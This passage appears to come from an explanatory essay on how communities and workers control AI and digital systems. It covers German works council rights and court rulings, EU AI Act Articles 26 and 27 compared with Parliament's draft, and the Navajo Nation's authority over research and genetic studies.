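In 2016, the Federal Labour Court held that a blood donation service needed its works council's agreement to let visitors post comments on its Facebook page, because donors could use them to criticise individual employees. In January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court held that a works council had no right under this rule to block ChatGPT. The employer had allowed staff to use it in a browser through their own private accounts, and the court found that the employer couldn't see what they did there. The result might well have been different if the company had provided the accounts and could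 read the usage data.

The right also doesn't apply where a law leaves the employer no choice. In 2022, the Federal Labour Court ruled that a works council couldn't force an employer to introduce electronic time recording, because employers already had a legal duty to record working hours. Some monitoring is unlawful even if a conciliation board approves it. In 2017, the same court struck down a board's decision to allow constant, detailed statistics on the work of individual employees at an insurance company, because the monitoring violated their right to privacy.

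In 2021, Parliament changed the law so that works councils no longer have to prove they need an outside expert when they have to assess the introduction or use of AI. The employer pays for the expert. This partly answers the objection that ordinary people can't judge software, because it gives them someone to question the seller's claims.

There is little evidence on how often works councils keep a system out. *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (Genz, Bellmann and Matthes, 2019) analyses a large 2016 survey of German workplaces. Workplaces with a works council had less digital technology on average than comparable ones without. But where many employees did physically demanding work, works councils seemed to encourage the technology. This suggests that they don't oppose digital technology in general, but the survey can't show whether any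 particular system was harmful or whether a works council rejected it.

In a case study of call centres in Germany and Norway, Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady (2023) found that employee representatives had used their legal rights to negotiate limits on how managers could use data about individual workers. Such agreements more often change how a company uses a system than whether it has one.

Fewer than one in ten eligible private workplaces in Germany have a works council, but most large companies do, so works councils represent roughly two in five private-sector employees. They don't represent customers. At the insurer, the works council could protect employees from being timed, but people with irregular incomes whose claims the software wrongly rejected would have no say.

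### What the AI Act requires instead

The EU's AI Act gives employees much less say than German law does. Under Article 26(7), an employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work, but it doesn't have to consult them. In its June 2023 position, the European Parliament wanted employers to consult workers' representatives "with a view to reaching an agreement". The final text omits this requirement and refers only to existing EU and national rules on informing workers.

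The Act lets countries keep or introduce laws that protect workers better, so German codetermination remains in force. An employee in a country without such laws may receive a notice and have no way to act on it, though knowing about the system could help her make a complaint or organise with her colleagues.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. These deployers include public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The benefits agency would have to describe how it will use the software, who is likely to be affected, which harms they might suffer, how people will oversee the system and what the agency will do if something goes wrong. It would then have to report the results to the market surveillance authority, the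 regulator that enforces the Act.

This assessment resembles Oakland's impact report, but no vote follows it, and the regulator doesn't have to approve it before the agency switches on the software. The agency could write that the missed-appointments rule might leave people without money for food, describe its complaints procedure and still use the software.

Under Parliament's version of the Act, most deployers would have had to involve representatives of the affected groups as far as possible and give bodies such as equality authorities and consumer agencies six weeks to respond. A deployer that couldn't find a way to reduce the risks would have had to refrain from using the system. The final Act mentions participation only in a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the law but imposes no duty of its own. It says deployers "could involve" representatives of affected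 people where appropriate.

Even Parliament's version was only a form of consultation, since the deployer would have judged for itself whether its plan was good enough. But it would have given claimants a chance to mention the late appointment letters before anyone lost a payment because of the software. Article 27 of the final text doesn't require an agency to ask them.

### The Navajo Nation's control over research

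The Navajo Nation, whose territory covers parts of Arizona, New Mexico and Utah, makes community consent binding through its own law, without depending on a city or an employer. Researchers who want to study people on its land must get permission from the Navajo Nation Human Research Review Board, and they need the board's approval before they publish. The Nation also claims ownership of the data they collect.

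In 2002, the Nation used this power to impose a moratorium on all genetic studies, partly out of concern about what researchers might later do with people's samples. An individual Navajo volunteer couldn't override the moratorium by signing a consent form. Collective decisions suit genetic data because one person's sample also reveals something about their relatives.

The board's authority comes from the Nation's power to govern itself, which most affected communities don't have. It covers research, but not every AI system that a company or government might use on Navajo people. It is also much weaker outside the Nation's territory. A hospital in Phoenix doesn't need the board's permission to treat Navajo patients and hold their records, and a developer doesn't need it to train a model on text Navajo speakers have posted online.
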